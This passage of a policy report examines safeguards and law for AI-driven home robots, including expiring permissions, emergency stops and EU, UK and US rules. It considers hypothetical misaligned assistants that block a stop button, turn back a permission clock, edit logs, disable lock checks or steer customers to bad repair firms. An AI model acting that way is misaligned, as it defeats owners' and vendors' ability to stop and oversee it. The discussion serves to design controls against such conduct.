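Vendors can make stopping the default by giving the robot a permission that expires. Perez describes proposals for AI chips that keep running only if somebody regularly renews their authorisation. A home robot's permission to use its arms could work the same way. If the permission lasted 24 hours, the vendor could stop renewing it, and even a robot that had gone offline would lose the use of its arms within a day. A separate chip should hold the clock and check the renewal, since an assistant with control of the main computer might otherwise set the clock back.

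Expiring permissions inconvenience honest customers with bad internet connections. During a two-day outage, a robot with a 24-hour permission would lose the use of its arms for at least one day. A vendor could make permissions last a few hours for a strong humanoid and several weeks for a vacuum cleaner. It should also leave some functions permanently available, so that a broken router doesn't stop a robot from helping someone out of bed.

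If the vendor goes out of business, expiring permissions are no longer renewed and every robot stops. This may be safe, but it leaves customers with robots they can't use. If the permissions don't expire, the robots keep working, but there may be nobody left to stop them or repair their software.

A vendor can prepare for going out of business while it still has money and staff. It could write a final update that removes the assistant and leaves the owner with simple local controls, and deposit the recovery key with an independent organisation that could release the update. It should also decide in advance what happens to its other keys. Otherwise, whoever buys its signing keys and servers in a bankruptcy may be able to push updates to the devices in its customers' homes.

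## What the law requires of device makers

Vendors can choose many of their safeguards, but the law requires some. The table lists the main laws in the EU, the UK and the United States as of early December 2026.

| Law | When it applies | Main effect on home devices |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Makers must build secure products and supply security updates |
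| EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | From 20 January 2027 | Robots that count as machinery need safe controls and a way to stop |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers must compensate people whom defective software injures |
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, with regulations of 2023 | Since 29 April 2024 | Makers can't use shared default passwords and must say how long updates will last |
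| US Covered List entry for robots | Since 28 July 2026 | New foreign-made models can't go on sale without an exemption |

### Updates and the right to refuse them

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all products that connect to a network or another device, including phones, speakers and home robots. Makers must protect these products against unauthorised access. This duty also covers a maker's own servers if the product needs them for one of its functions, so it would apply to the careless access rules behind the Romo and Shark flaws. It is less clear whether the duty covers an AI model that another company runs, although many assistants depend on one.

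Makers must fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Where automatic installation is suitable, it must be on by default, but owners must be able to turn it off easily and postpone updates. Makers must also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible. An owner could then install a security fix on a speaker without also accepting a new assistant.

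The right to refuse updates would protect some people from a misaligned assistant with update-level access, because an altered update wouldn't install automatically on their devices. But most people leave default settings alone, so most devices would still receive it. Refusing updates also has no effect on the instructions and models on a vendor's servers.

A duty to keep devices updatable helps close security holes, but it also keeps open a channel that a misaligned assistant could use. On present evidence the benefit outweighs the risk, since criminals already exploit unpatched devices in large numbers and no misaligned assistant is known to have taken control of an update system. The Act does little to make such a takeover harder. It requires makers to distribute updates securely, but it doesn't specify offline keys or multiple signatures, and leaves such choices to the maker's own risk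 assessment.

The UK's rules require much less. They ban passwords that are the same on every unit, and they require makers to tell people how to report a flaw and how long security updates will continue. They set no minimum for that period, so a maker could lawfully promise a short one. The password ban would cover a default password like the one on Unitree's Go1 robot dog, but not the single encryption key that Unitree built into all its G1 humanoids, because the regulations don't count encryption keys as passwords.

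### What a vendor has to report

Since September 2026, a maker that learns of an "actively exploited" flaw in a product has had to warn a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send them more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The rule also covers products that were already on sale when it took effect.

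A flaw counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers who test a product in good faith are not malicious actors, so the known tests of the Romo and Shark vacuums would probably not have triggered a report. It is unclear whether a misaligned assistant counts as one, because the Act's drafters were evidently thinking of people. Even if it does, an assistant that unlocks a door with its ordinary permissions may not have exploited any flaw.

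Makers must also report severe incidents, whether or not they know of a flaw. An incident is severe if, for example, it damages a product's ability to protect important data or functions. This probably covers an assistant that disabled a lock's access checks. An assistant that quietly steered customers toward bad repair firms would leave the product's security intact, so the maker could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

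The Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to functions, although the user can opt out. These records could help investigators, but the Act does not explicitly require device makers to prevent an assistant from editing them.

### Stops for robots

The Machinery Regulation covers physical control in more detail. Annex III requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A robot whose AI model could block the stop button, like the robot dog in Palisade's experiment, would very probably break this rule, even though the rule doesn't mention AI models.

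Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must meet further requirements. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It is debatable whether these requirements cover a robot with a language model. A maker could argue that the robot doesn't evolve because the model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, while a regulator could argue that it does because its memory changes after every conversation.

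Mobile machines that work without a constant operator also need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine remotely. The only commands that person can send through it are to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. This is close to a narrow override, but it is for supervising individual machines, and the regulation does not require one vendor to be able to stop all of them.

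These rules will not apply to many home robots. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover them. A robot vacuum almost certainly fits this exclusion. A humanoid that folds laundry might also fit, depending on whether a regulator regards it as an appliance. If so, it would still have to meet general safety requirements, but not the detailed ones on emergency stops. This classification matters most for strong, mobile robots with hands, the kind that worried RAND's researchers.

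### Who pays for the damage

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If a robot scalds a child, the family would not need to show whether the cause was a malfunction, poor perception or the model's own goal. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as its logs. It can also presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

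A maker is now liable, even after the product leaves the factory, for defects that its updates introduce and for harm caused by the lack of an update needed for safety. If the owner refuses such an update, however, the maker may escape liability, so owners who use their right to decline updates under the Cyber Resilience Act take on some legal risk.

The maker may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though EU countries can restrict it. This defence could be important in cases of misalignment, because nobody can reliably detect a hidden aim in a model. It is weaker if the maker still controls the product through updates, since the relevant knowledge then includes whatever researchers learn while the maker has that control.

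The directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not for financial loss alone. It would therefore give no claim to customers whom an assistant had steered into needless spending, and it offers little to an owner whose companion robot damaged their family relationships.

### The American decision on foreign robots

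The United States has concentrated on where robots are made. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorise most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The FCC (2026) cites the agencies' conclusion that dependence on foreign robots threatens the supply chain, and that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to watch Americans.

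According to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, the agencies relied partly on known security failures: remote access to thousands of home robots in early 2026, the 2025 flaw in Unitree's humanoids and an apparent backdoor in robot dogs. The first is almost certainly the Romo case. K&L Gates says those robots were in American homes, but The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* says they were in homes worldwide, which fits Azdoufal's data.

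The FCC's definition of advanced robotic devices covers robots that move on the ground, work at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls functions such as navigation, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn mowers can qualify, according to K&L Gates. Phones and smart speakers don't qualify, and a companion robot small enough to clip onto a bag is presumably too light.

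The decision blocks only new models. According to a fact sheet (FCC, 2026), shops can continue to import and sell models the FCC has already authorised, owners can keep their robots, and the federal government can still buy new ones. Already authorised robots with the flaws the agencies cited could therefore stay on sale.

The FCC also had to prevent its own rules from making those robots less safe. Under a change that took effect in December 2025, makers can't modify equipment on the Covered List, even with a security patch. On the day of the decision, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended this ban until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers. The waiver lets makers fix known flaws in Americans' robots, but it also lets foreign vendors send new software to robots that the government fears someone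 could commandeer. The FCC faced the same trade-off as the EU and also chose to allow updates.

Hardware changes still need separate permission. In October the FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot, according to another Wiley alert, *Covered List Roundup*. This could matter for safety, because a maker would need permission to add a physical motor cut-off to an existing model.

A new model can avoid the ban if it qualifies as American-made or if the Department of War grants it conditional approval. Qualifying as American-made requires domestic parts to account for more than 65% of the cost of the model's components. Casper (2026), in *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*, puts the threshold at 75% from 2029, while K&L Gates gives 70%. An application for conditional approval must include a plan to establish or expand manufacturing in the United States, and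 the International Federation of Robotics says the application also covers software design and cybersecurity controls.

On 9 September the FCC (2026) announced the first approvals for robots, covering four models from the Swedish company Husqvarna. They are lawn mowers, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*.

The robotics industry is divided over the FCC's decision. In a survey of 14 companies by MassRobotics, a Boston non-profit, six considered it beneficial, six considered it detrimental and two expected no effect (Demaitre, 2026, *MassRobotics shares member survey results around FCC restrictions*). Companies that already manufactured in the United States tended to like it, while those that relied on foreign suppliers tended not to. The sample is tiny, but the split is consistent with the companies' commercial interests. Erik Nieves,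 who runs Plus One Robotics, told Manufacturing Dive that he had expected limits on Chinese robots but was surprised that the ban also covered robots from American trade partners. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, said companies were complaining of a "haphazard and chaotic" process. Some critics see the decision as protectionism more than security, according to IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*.

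The critics have a point, because the place of manufacture is a poor measure of security. A robot built in Ohio could have an unrestricted message broker, and a German one could be very secure. Place of manufacture is an even poorer measure of misalignment, since an American robot running an American model with a hidden aim would need no approval under this decision. The ban may still reduce the danger by slowing the arrival of cheap humanoids in American homes.

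The FCC also listed foreign power inverters, which convert electricity from sources such as solar panels for use in homes or on the grid. The agencies feared that someone could switch them off remotely. Casper reports that on 20 August the FCC narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the grid. The listing addresses part of the danger from coordinated appliances, but it does not cover electric heaters, whoever makes them.

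### Whether the override must be independent

None of these laws requires a vendor to have an override for its whole fleet, or to keep one independent of the assistant. The Machinery Regulation comes closest. Its rule that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping would in practice force many makers to keep the emergency stop independent of the model. But the rule applies to each machine separately, and probably not to most robots now in homes.

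The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. For high-risk AI systems, Article 14 calls for human overseers to be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article does not require the button to work without the system's cooperation, and an ordinary home assistant is unlikely to be classed as high-risk.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to assess cybersecurity risks and design against them, which could also lead to controls that are independent of the assistant. A cautious maker might include its own assistant among those risks, but another might consider only hackers, send its stop command through software that the assistant can edit, and still believe it had met every requirement. Regulators could clarify the requirement through technical standards, for example by making makers show that a stop command works while the assistant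 is trying to block it.
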